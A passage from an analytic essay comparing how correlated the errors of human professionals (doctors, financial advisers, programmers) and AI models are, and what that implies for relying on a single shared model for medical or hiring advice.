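They also consider whether a shared algorithm is more likely to exclude a whole social group. Suppose 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs at 90 firms, and ten of the candidates belong to one group. With a shared algorithm, the whole group misses out only if it takes the bottom ten places. With 90 separate algorithms, a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second can still miss out if each firm has a different favourite. The whole group can therefore miss out even if the algorithms don't all put it at the bottom, so its exclusion is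 more likely than all 90 agreeing on that ranking.

Whether one shared algorithm is riskier than several separate ones depends on the algorithms available. If each of them ranks some group last, sharing one is certain to exclude a group. If none does, sharing one never excludes a whole group, but using separate ones still might by accident. Hedden and Raghavan don't think either assumption is obviously more realistic.

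They are also unconvinced that fairness requires giving everyone some chance. Even if two candidates deserve chances of 90% and 10%, giving the first the job for certain is closer to those chances than tossing a coin. This is a good objection to an even lottery, but not to one that gives each candidate the chance they deserve.

The fixed-jobs reply fails for most medical advice because no fixed number of patients has to get a wrong diagnosis. However, this difference also makes accuracy more valuable in medicine than in hiring. A perfect hiring algorithm would still leave ten of the 100 candidates without a job, while a perfect medical adviser would leave nobody with a wrong diagnosis. In medicine, the reply holds only where advice rations something scarce, for example if a model decides which patients get a clinic's 50 appointments.

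### Pooling many judgments in one algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan claim, more ambitiously, that a shared algorithm can capture the benefits of variety. Its developer could combine many algorithms into one, called an ensemble, and let everyone use the result.

They tested this in a simulation with 1,000 candidates, whose true values came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Firms saw only estimates of these values, with errors that had a standard deviation of 0.5. The researchers compared three systems:

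- In ordinary monoculture, all firms shared one estimate of each candidate.
- In polyculture, each firm had its own estimate, with independent errors.
- In ensemble monoculture, all firms shared the average of the estimates that the separate firms would have made.

A system scored 1 if the firms hired the best possible set of candidates and 0 if they hired the worst. Hedden and Raghavan averaged the scores over 1,000 runs and varied the number of firms. They also tried two kinds of market, one in which firms hired in turn and one that matched candidates and firms all at once. The ensemble always came first, polyculture was close behind, and ordinary monoculture was further back.

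The ensemble does better because every firm benefits from all the information, while under polyculture each firm uses only its own share of it. With 25 firms, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the errors from 0.5 to 0.1.

Hedden and Raghavan concede that this is a real advantage of variety over ordinary monoculture. If the shared algorithm is only as good as each of the separate ones, the separate ones produce better hires. The simulation probably overstates the gap because it assumes independent errors, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that humans or algorithms err independently. Even so, the simulation does not support replacing many professionals with one model that is only as good as each of them.

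They also admit that ensembles may be impractical. A developer building one from hiring managers would have to ask every manager about every candidate, which defeats the purpose of having an algorithm. They expect competition to help, since a firm can gain by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. It is less clear that patients could spot a chatbot that has information the popular one lacks.

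A medical chatbot falls between an ordinary shared algorithm and an ensemble. Its training data include the writing of many doctors, so it may combine some of their knowledge, but it doesn't have 25 separate examinations of the patient. A developer could cheaply combine the answers of several models instead, though this would help less than in the simulation if the models share errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting among language models wasn't a dependable way to improve their judgments, because their votes weren't independent.

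### Learning which option is best

Perhaps the most compelling objection, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that a shared algorithm may stop people from trying new things. Suppose one drug works for 60% of patients and another for 50%, and doctors have tried each on five people. The better drug will have the worse record about 26% of the time. An adviser that always recommends the drug with the best record will then recommend the worse drug, and doctors who follow it will learn nothing more about the better drug unless the worse drug's record drops below the better drug's.

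If several advisers keep separate records, it is more likely that one of them will get a run of bad results from the worse drug, switch, and discover the better one. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, such advisers are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better option.

They then ran a version for hiring, with 100 candidates and 200 rounds. In each round, the firms took turns hiring whoever looked best to them, so they couldn't all choose the same person. Firms with separate starting information still made better hires than firms with a single shared set, and produced better evidence about who the best candidates were. But when all the firms shared the combined starting information, they made better hires than either group, and their evidence was about as good as that from separate firms.

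Large platforms already reduce this problem by showing people some options that don't look best. Users who ignore the recommendation also help. In medicine, clinical trials are a better remedy, since they test treatments on purpose instead of relying on doctors to disagree. The objection is therefore strongest for advice that nobody tests in a trial, such as how many days to wait before seeing someone about a cough.

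### Correcting an algorithm and correcting people

If a consistent adviser is biased, all its users suffer from the same bias. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan argues that the bias is also easier to find and remove. In *Discrimination by Algorithm and People* (2019), he compares two of his own studies.

In the first, he and his colleagues sent employers thousands of CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with typically white names got callbacks about 8.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for typically black names. The study showed that employers discriminated, but it didn't give him a way to stop them, because he couldn't correct how hiring managers think.

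The second study examined an algorithm that selected patients with complex illnesses for extra care. Its designers had trained it to predict patients' medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had worse access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and the algorithm gave them lower scores. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, black patients had about 28% more chronic illnesses than white patients. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they developed a correction that reduced the gap by about 84%, and the manufacturer planned to start rolling it out.

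Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, make a similar argument about the law. A court can't find out what a manager would have done if an applicant had been a man instead of a woman, because the manager may lie or may not know. With an algorithm, an investigator can change the input and run it again. But they argue that the law must require companies to keep the data and components of their algorithms and let others test them. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

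The health care example also supports the critics. Mullainathan says that such algorithms already covered more than 120 million people in the United States, and that outsiders rarely get to study one from the inside. The bias was easy to correct once somebody found it, but by then it could have affected a great many patients.

The argument applies only partly to chatbots. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss algorithms that screen people by predicting a specific outcome, and they note that other kinds need a separate analysis. Investigators can vary the questions they put to a chatbot, as the researchers who tested ChatGPT Health did when they changed the patient's circumstances. But a chatbot may be harder to repair, because its developer can't usually fix bad advice about asthma by replacing one prediction target with another. An update can also introduce new errors, as happened when the Amazon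 system began failing on as many of people's shared hard cases as it fixed. Even an easily fixed fault does harm until the developer fixes it, so the argument depends on how quickly developers do that.

### How accurate the model has to be

Sometimes the gain in accuracy is so large that the other arguments hardly matter. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an analysis of New York bail decisions that estimated an algorithm could jail 42% fewer people before trial without increasing crime. Where the gain is smaller, how accurate a model must be depends on what happens after the first answer.

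If everyone asks once and acts on the answer, and every error does the same harm, a single model is expected to do less harm than many professionals whenever its average error rate is lower than theirs, even if only slightly, because correlation between errors doesn't change their expected number.

The model needs a larger advantage if patients who rely on doctors often see a second one, while patients who rely on the model can only ask it again. Suppose each doctor is wrong in 2% of cases and the correlation between two doctors' errors is 0.1. The second doctor then catches about 88% of the first one's errors. Suppose also that a second doctor never overturns good advice, and that the model gives the same answer every time.

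| Share of patients who see a second doctor | Error rate the model has to beat | How many times fewer errors than one doctor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1 |
| A quarter | 1.56% | 1.3 |
| Half | 1.12% | 1.8 |
| All | 0.24% | 8.5 |

Any advantage in accuracy is enough to favour the model if its users are as likely to see a doctor afterwards as a doctor's patients are to see a second one, and if that doctor catches the model's misses as often as a second doctor catches the first one's. The case for a single model is therefore easier to make while patients can still see doctors than if the model replaces them.

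Even a model that does much better than doctors on average can have blind spots. A hospital that knew about a blind spot could send the affected patients to a doctor and let the model advise the rest.

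## How independent the errors of human professionals are

People who prefer many human professionals to one AI model usually assume that the professionals make different mistakes, which is partly true. Several doctors' diagnoses combined are much more accurate than a typical doctor's, which couldn't happen if the doctors were all wrong about the same patients. But professionals also learn some of the same false things, and they tend to find the same cases hard.

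### What happens when doctors pool their diagnoses

Some causes of error differ from one doctor to the next. Amoei and colleagues cite a survey of 6,695 physicians that linked burnout and fatigue to self-reported major errors, and a study that found doctors give too much weight to diagnoses they have recently come across. Two doctors are unlikely to be exhausted on the same day or to have just seen the same rare disease.

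Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, measured how much a group gains from such differences. They used 1,572 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students write up cases for others to diagnose. For each case they sampled ten people who had diagnosed it independently, and counted a person as right if the correct diagnosis was among that person's first three. To combine a group's answers, they gave first choices a weight of 1, second choices ½ and third choices ⅓, then checked whether the correct diagnosis was in the top three of the combined list.

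| People in the group | Cases diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 75.0% |
| 5 | 80.3% |
| 9 | 85.6% |

A fifth of the participants were students and most of the others were still in specialist training, but groups of nine without students did about as well. Pairs of people from outside a specialty did better (77.7%) than specialists working alone on cases in their own field (66.3%).

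If everyone erred on the same cases, nobody in the group would have the right diagnosis for the 37.5% of cases that one person misses, so accuracy would stay at 62.5% however many people joined.

The figures also limit how strongly the errors can be correlated. A pair's combined list can include the correct diagnosis only if at least one of the two people named it, so both were wrong in at most 25% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 14%. The correlation between their errors was therefore at most about 0.47. It was probably lower, because a combined list sometimes leaves out a correct diagnosis that one person made.

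Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, criticised how Barnett and colleagues scored the groups. The graders treated different names for the correct diagnosis as one answer, but not different names for a wrong diagnosis, so a popular wrong answer could lose because its votes were split. Kurvers and colleagues matched the names automatically for 1,333 of the same cases. Their stricter matching lowered the scores, but pooling still raised accuracy, from 46% for one person to 76% for a group of ten.

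Pooling doctors' diagnoses works well partly because there are many ways to be wrong. Doctors who miss a diagnosis may name different diseases, so the correct one can get the most votes even if only a few doctors choose it. A patient who gets two different wrong diagnoses also has a reason to keep asking, unlike one who gets the same wrong diagnosis twice.

Results for general practitioners (GPs) were more mixed. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) simulated groups of three to nine GPs and took each group's most common diagnosis as its answer. The data came from two earlier experiments. In one, 260 GPs diagnosed nine written cases, and in the other, 30 GPs diagnosed twelve actors playing patients. Pooling raised average accuracy in both. It helped in eight of the nine written cases, but it reduced accuracy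 in five of the twelve acted cases when GPs worked without diagnostic software.

Unaided GPs diagnosed 48% of the acted cases correctly, compared with 63% of the written ones. If most GPs settle on the same wrong diagnosis, taking a vote among them is more likely to produce that diagnosis than asking a single GP.

Blanchard and colleagues also tried following the most confident or the most experienced GP in each group. In the acted cases, confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Following the most experienced GP made the results worse in both experiments. A patient who gets conflicting opinions therefore can't safely pick the doctor who sounds surest.

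### Why larger groups stop helping

In the diagnosis study, the second person added 12.5 percentage points and the next seven together added only about 11. Some slowing would occur even with independent errors, but correlation also puts a limit on the total gain. This is easiest to show with forecasts, where people average numbers. Suppose each of *n* forecasters makes errors with variance σ², and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ. Then

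variance of the average forecast's error = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/*n*]

Adding forecasters shrinks the second term but not the first. If ρ is 0.2, averaging five people's forecasts cuts the variance to 36% of one person's, and averaging ten cuts it to 28%, but adding more people can never bring it below 20%.

*On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) reports that a model in which every pair of forecasters' errors has the same correlation fits the growth and inflation forecasts in a long-running survey of US professional forecasters almost perfectly. Averaging the forecasts of five to ten people provides most of the available gain in accuracy.

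Still, the gain from averaging can be large. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, 208 academic experts predicted the effects of 15 treatments in an experiment, and 96% of them did worse than the average of all their forecasts. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) explains that a panel whose members' errors are less alike can even beat a more expert panel.

### When a whole profession is wrong

Pooling judgments can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. In the 1980s, many doctors gave encainide or flecainide, drugs that steady the heart's rhythm, to people who had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra heartbeats. Doctors expected the drugs to save lives because survivors with these extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs suppressed the beats.

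The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two drugs on patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. Some patients stayed on one of the drugs and others got a placebo. After an average of ten months, the death rate was more than twice as high on the drugs (63 of 755 patients) as on placebo (26 of 743).

A second opinion often wouldn't have helped these patients, because the second doctor had learned the same reasoning as the first. Doctors couldn't easily discover the error from experience either. The extra beats went away, as they had hoped, and at the trial's death rate, a doctor who treated ten such patients for ten months had about a 42% chance of seeing none of them die. It took a trial to reveal the error. Not every doctor prescribed the drugs, but those who did were making much the same mistake, like a model that repeats an error across patients.

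Financial advisers also share a costly belief. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) studied more than 4,000 advisers at two Canadian firms and almost 500,000 of their clients between 1999 and 2013. The advisers tended to recommend frequent trading and expensive funds whose managers try to beat the market. The paper attributes this advice to mistaken beliefs, whereas a common explanation is that advisers knowingly give bad advice because they earn commission on such funds.

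But the advisers invested their own money in the same way. Their funds charged an average of 2.44% a year, compared with 2.35% for their clients' funds. After fees and an adjustment for risk, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than they would have from passive investments, which track the market. The advisers kept investing this way after they left the industry, when they no longer had clients to impress.

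Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that many of these advisers sincerely believed in what they sold. Investors who choose their own funds have similar habits, so a client probably wouldn't notice the mistake. In a 2018 draft of the paper, the researchers caution that conflicts of interest may still matter for some advisers, and that firms may attract people who sincerely believe in expensive products.

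The same advisers differed in other ways. Clients often bought the same funds as their own adviser but rarely those of other advisers. In *Retail Financial Advice*, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017) studied the share of each client's portfolio in risky assets, using data on more than 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients at four Canadian firms. Clients' age, income, risk tolerance and other recorded characteristics explained only 12% of the variation in that share. The client's adviser alone explained 22%, and adviser and client characteristics together explained 30%.

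Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile for risk to one at the 75th changed the risky share by 20 percentage points. To check whether this was because cautious people choose cautious advisers, the researchers followed clients whose adviser had died, retired or resigned. Those clients' portfolios moved towards what the new adviser's other clients held.

A second financial adviser might well correct an unsuitable level of risk but would probably recommend the same kind of expensive fund. Whether human advisers' errors are independent therefore depends on the type of error. Their disagreements about risk are mostly inconsistency, which Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call noise, while their faith in expensive funds is a shared bias.

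### Why separate minds fail on the same cases

Professionals can fail together even if they share no mistaken belief and never talk to each other. The best-known demonstration comes from software. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program and combining the outputs by vote. This method works best if the programs fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether they do.

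Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They gave all the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the task with each other. Each of the 27 resulting programs had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran them all on the same million random cases.

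Six of the programs never failed, and the worst got 99% of cases right. Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them too. Chance would have produced less than one shared failure between them. The correlation between those two programs' errors was about 0.59.

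Some students had made the same mistakes. For example, more than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. The programmer with the most experience of this type of system, who had worked at two national laboratories, also made several of the common mistakes. The programs were small and written mostly by people with little professional experience, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other work. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the faults and concluded that minor changes to the programmers' working environment wouldn't do much to reduce them.

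Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separately written programs should be expected to fail together. Let θ be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on a given case. If we pick two programmers at random, the chance that both their programs fail on that case is θ². Averaging over all cases gives

chance that both fail = *p*² + variance of θ

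where *p* is the average of θ, or the overall error rate. Independence would give *p*² alone, so the errors are independent only if every case is equally hard. Any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common, even though neither programmer influences the other.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins in conditions that affect both. Suppose each coin lands tails 40% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other, and the conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if the tosses were independent.

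The formula applies to doctors too. Suppose that one asthma patient in twenty plays down their symptoms, and that 21% of doctors would wrongly send such a patient home, compared with 1% for a patient with obvious symptoms. The overall error rate is 2%, and the difference in difficulty alone produces a correlation of about 0.1 between two doctors' errors on the same patient.

Physicians and AI systems may also find the same cases hard. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), all five AI systems tested got the leading diagnosis wrong in eight of 150 cases. Every physician who took part also got it wrong in seven of those eight.

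A case can also have a high θ without seeming difficult. Most doctors who prescribed the heart drugs probably felt no doubt about them. The value of θ depends only on how many professionals would get the case wrong, whether because the symptoms are puzzling or because the whole profession has learned something false.

Eckhardt and Lee also worked out what happens when more programs vote. In one hypothetical example, five programs would be enough to bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but with realistic variation in difficulty it would take seventeen. If most programmers fail on some cases, adding programs makes the vote on those cases worse. For example, if 60% of programmers would get a case wrong, one program fails with a probability of 60%, but a majority of three fails with a probability of about 65%. The GPs' votes on the harder acted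 cases probably went wrong for a similar reason.

A better approach is to choose advisers who work differently. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to programs written with deliberately different methods and finds that such programs are less likely to fail together. By the same reasoning, an asthma patient may gain more from a doctor who orders a different test than from one who asks the same questions again.

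### How large the correlation is

The clearest figure comes from forecasting, where Spiro, citing work by Mannes and colleagues, gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors. But this measures whether two people's forecasts are off in the same direction and by similar amounts, not how often two doctors would both wrongly send the same patient home.

For diagnosis, the upper limit of about 0.47 comes from online teaching cases. The platform removes cases that users find unclear, and Kurvers and colleagues warn that this may leave out very difficult or rare ones. If so, doctors' errors could be more alike in ordinary practice. The two dermatologists whom Toups and colleagues studied failed together more often than expected by chance, but one pair is too few to establish a typical value. None of these figures is a good estimate for triage, where the error rate may be far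 lower and different cases may be hard.

In law and hiring, it is hard even to say which decisions were wrong. The asylum judges described in the book on noise disagreed, but without a correct answer for each applicant we can't work out how often two judges would make the same mistake. Kline, Rose and Walters avoided part of this problem by inventing equally appealing job applicants. Employers rejected them almost independently, which suggests a low correlation between the employers' errors, although some employers probably used software to screen applications. The Canadian studies of financial advice measured how similar people's portfolios were, not how often two advisers would fail the same client.

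Medicine has a milder version of the same problem. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians who rated consultations often disagreed about whether there had been an error. Their agreement scored 0.26 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If the official answer to a case is wrong, two doctors who got it right will both be marked wrong, which makes doctors' errors look more alike than they are.

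Measured correlations can also be too low, which may matter more, because they tend to miss the errors that professionals share most widely. Researchers usually take the correct answer from other experts, so if the whole profession is wrong, nobody's answer counts as an error. A panel of cardiologists in 1985, for example, might well have marked the heart drugs as the right treatment.

This uncertainty greatly affects how accurate a single model has to be. Suppose again that each doctor is wrong about 2% of patients and every patient sees two doctors. If the correlation between the doctors' errors is 0.1, a model needs an error rate below 0.24% to do better than the two doctors. If the correlation is 0.3, the second doctor catches only 69% of the first one's mistakes, so an error rate below about 0.63% is enough.

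## How alike the errors of AI models are

AI models can make the same errors as each other for some of the same reasons doctors do. Some cases are hard for all of them, and they learn from much of the same text. But a chatbot can also give different answers to the same question, so not every error it makes is one it would make every time. How often patients encounter the same mistake again depends on how often one model repeats it and on whether other companies' models make it too.

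### Asking the same model again

Suppose two models each give wrong advice in 2% of consultations. The first has blind spots that make it wrong every time for the same 2% of patients. The second is wrong one time in five for 10% of patients and always right for the rest. If every patient asks three times, the first model gives 2% of patients wrong advice all three times, while the second does so for only 0.08% (0.1 × 0.2³).

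A developer could look for errors by asking a model each question three times and checking whether the answers differ. The model without blind spots would give differing answers for 48% of its difficult patients, but the model with blind spots would give the same answer every time, so this check couldn't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. Taking a vote among the three answers wouldn't correct its errors either.

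AI models make both kinds of error on medical tests. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), the small model Gemma 2 answered 200 medical exam questions, each under five styles of prompt. It chose the same wrong option all five times on 77 of them. Gemma 2 is much weaker than the models behind popular chatbots, which probably repeat far fewer errors on questions like these. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that how consistently a model answered on a medical topic didn't predict how prone it was to known mistakes on that topic.

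Other errors appear only some of the time. Amoei and colleagues cite a study in which models' accuracy changed when the same clinical information was reordered. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven consumer AI systems on difficult cases from real patients, and presented six of the cases as both multiple-choice and open questions. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, a system passed in one format and failed in the other. The researchers asked each question only once, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

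An AI model can give the same advice in different words. The small models tested in *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) almost never phrased an answer the same way twice, but the meaning stayed largely the same.

In the primary care study *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Doctorina, a medical chatbot for patients, diagnosed the same 150 simulated patients in two separate runs. Its leading diagnosis was wrong for 27 patients in the main run, 29 in the other, and 17 in both. These counts include a few technical failures. Asking again would have produced the right diagnosis for 10 of the 27 patients misdiagnosed in the main run, although a patient with two different diagnoses wouldn't know which to believe.

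### When a clinician suggests the answer

A model's errors also depend on what the user has already said. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published hospital cases to eight models in 21 configurations, 20 times each. The models first worked alone, then saw each case again with a clinician's list of likely diagnoses and next steps, along with an instruction to do their own analysis.

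When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it in their own lists 5.4 percentage points less often, on average, than when they worked alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an old model, and zero for one configuration of Gemini 3 Pro. When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often, though some of that increase came from copying the clinician's list.

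A model that would have judged a case correctly on its own can therefore repeat the clinician's mistake. When the clinician gives an opinion first, the two make correlated errors, even if their errors would have been unrelated had they worked separately.

The misleading lists also contained next steps that could have harmed the patient. On average, models repeated 32% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of the 20 runs, but only 5% in more than half of the runs. Keeping only the steps a model recommends in most runs would remove most of this advice, but also about a fifth of the helpful steps. It can't remove harmful steps that a model repeats nearly every time, and GPT-4o repeated 30% of the potentially fatal steps in most runs.

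Lopez and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy on three newer models, adding a statement that the clinician wasn't confident. The models then included the correct diagnosis about as often as they had when working alone, or more often.

### Models from different companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of different models, covering more than 350. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, models agreed on 42% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 13% by chance.

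Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their makers and designs differed. This may be partly because the questions that good models still miss tend to have one especially tempting wrong answer, or a mistake in the answer key. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

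These percentages don't measure how often two models are both wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures that separately from how often their wrong answers match, and one rate can be high while the other is low. In one clinical genetics task in *CGBench* (2025), all the models failed on 74.6% of the samples but tended to give different wrong answers. As with doctors, conflicting wrong answers at least give a patient a reason to keep asking.

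In forecasting, where errors have a size and direction, the correlation is higher. Spiro found a mean correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about future events. It was 0.78 without the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. At 0.77, averaging the three models' forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15%. At 0.2, which is typical for people according to the research Spiro cites, the reduction would be 53%.

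The comparison may exaggerate the difference between AI models and people. An event either happens or it doesn't, so part of each error comes from unpredictability that every forecaster faces. Two people who always said "50%" would have an error correlation of 1 without sharing any mistaken belief. Spiro also took the human range from other research instead of measuring it on the same questions.

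Spiro then looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth. After adjusting for that, Spiro found no statistically significant influence from the models.

This is weak evidence that people don't copy models' errors. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and Spiro thinks a reliable test would need about 500 questions. The Metaculus forecasts were also much more accurate than the models', so these forecasters had little reason to copy them, unlike patients asking a chatbot about asthma.

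### Newer measurements

Kim and colleagues' models included Llama 3.1, and Spiro's were from the GPT-4o generation, so both are now well out of date. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) covers newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among 15 models, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Pairs of models from different companies had almost the same correlation as the average pair.

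Chen argues that correlations between pairs of models can hide how often all the models in a group fail together. Suppose a test has four questions. Model A gets questions 1 and 2 wrong, model B gets 1 and 3 wrong, and model C gets 1 and 4 wrong. Any two of them share one error, the number expected by chance, yet all three fail question 1. If model C had got questions 2 and 3 wrong instead, every pair would still share one error, but the three would have no error in common.

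In a larger test, all 67 models got the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%) wrong. Chen's estimate from the pairwise correlations was only about 2%. A few of the 17 may be grading errors, since a program marked the answers. But when every model really is wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can produce a correct one.

Choosing a model from another company may not help much either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and read the judgments from the models' internal activity. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second method of reading the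 judgments, the correlation was again lower for pairs from different families, but the share was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

The reason is that shared errors depend on accuracy as well as correlation. For two models with different error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula for the chance that both are wrong becomes

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1−*p*₁)*p*₂(1−*p*₂)]

Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both are then wrong on 4.2% of claims. Replacing the second model with a less similar one that is wrong on 15% of claims might lower the correlation to 0.26, but both would then be wrong on 4.3% because the replacement is less accurate.

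*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compares models with people more directly. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones. Human annotators scored about 4 to 6 on the same measure. But the answer treated as correct was the one most of 100 annotators had chosen, which makes people look more independent than they are.

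### Evidence from medicine

Sharma and colleagues recently tested seven AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 32 cases. None passed more than 8, and all seven failed the same 11. If they had failed independently at the same rates, we would expect all seven to fail together on about six cases. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice questions, most systems chose the same wrong option. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture.

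However, the researchers accepted only cases with a feature they expected to mislead a model. The results show that current models share some blind spots, but not how often these occur in ordinary patients' cases.

The primary-care study is closer to everyday advice. It compared Doctorina with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, using simulated patients and consultations in Polish. Doctorina runs on older OpenAI models, so it isn't entirely separate from GPT-5.6. Its maker also has a commercial interest in the study. A co-founder of Doctorina, who is its chief medical officer, co-wrote the paper with several people who work for or with the company, among others.

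All five systems missed the leading diagnosis in eight of the 150 cases. If their errors were independent, this would happen in about one case in 1,000. The physicians were also wrong in seven of those eight cases, although each case went to only one or two of the eight participating physicians. Physicians were wrong 43% of the time overall, so if their errors were unrelated to the AI systems' errors, we would expect them to miss only three or four of the eight cases.

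So most of these eight cases were probably hard for everyone or had a doubtful official answer. Preferring a human wouldn't have helped these patients much. But eight cases are too few to show how often this happens.

The study also gives a rough idea of how much a patient gains by switching to another model. Of the 27 cases Doctorina got wrong, Kimi K3 got 12 right and Claude Opus 5 got 11. Doctorina got 10 right on a second run, so switching helped only slightly more than asking Doctorina again. At least one of the four other models was right in 19 of the 27 cases, but the patient would have had to consult all four and then pick the right answer.

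The study's counts imply a correlation of about 0.52 between the errors in Doctorina's two runs. Its errors correlated at 0.39 with Kimi K3's and 0.36 with Claude Opus 5's. Researchers have found similar correlations outside medicine.

| Source | Comparison between models | Average or range of error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Spiro | Three models' forecasts | 0.77 |
| Chen | 15 models on test questions | 0.38 to 0.46 |
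| Kohli | Nine models on language tasks | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Open models from different families on true or false claims | 0.26 to 0.35 |
| *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* | Doctorina and two other models on diagnoses | 0.36 to 0.39 |

Except for the forecasting result, these correlations are below 0.47, the upper limit for the correlation among the doctors and students who diagnosed online teaching cases. The true figure for those people may be much lower, so we can't yet tell whether different models' diagnostic errors are more alike than different doctors'. The difference between using one model and using several is clearer, because a single model has the same blind spots every time.

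### Mixing models

Suppose two models from different companies are each wrong in 2% of cases, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. The second model will then get 59% of the first one's misses right, whereas asking the first model again about a blind spot never helps. A second doctor would catch more, between 69% and 88%, if doctors' errors have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. The models' correlations come from tests with much higher error rates, so these figures are only a rough guide.

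When the two models disagree, somebody still has to decide which is right, and this is hard to automate. In Chen's mixture of easier tests, the best of the 15 models got 92.3% of questions right. Picking a correct answer whenever any model gave one would have raised this to 96.7%, but programs that tried to pick the best model for each question achieved at most about a tenth of that gain. Voting did no better in Kohli's tests, where the panel of nine beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on one dataset and did worse than that member on the other two.

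Disagreement between models is therefore more useful as a reason to send a patient to a doctor than as a way to find the right answer.

Developers could also try to train models whose errors differ. Cohen and colleagues show that if the aim is to avoid failing the same person twice, training two models, each on half of a dataset, can work better than training one model on all of it. Each of the two may be less accurate than the single model, but both may fail the same person less often than the single model does.

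They also prove a guarantee for models trained on the same data. It applies when the answer for a given person depends mostly on random choices made during training, and very little on which sample of data the developer happened to collect. Let *q* be the chance that one trained model fails that person, with *q* below one half. Let ρ now stand for how unstable the training is, meaning the chance that two samples lead to different answers when the random choices are the same. For all but a fraction √ρ of datasets at most, the chance that *k* models trained with fresh random choices all fail the person is no more than

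(2*q* + √ρ)ᵏ

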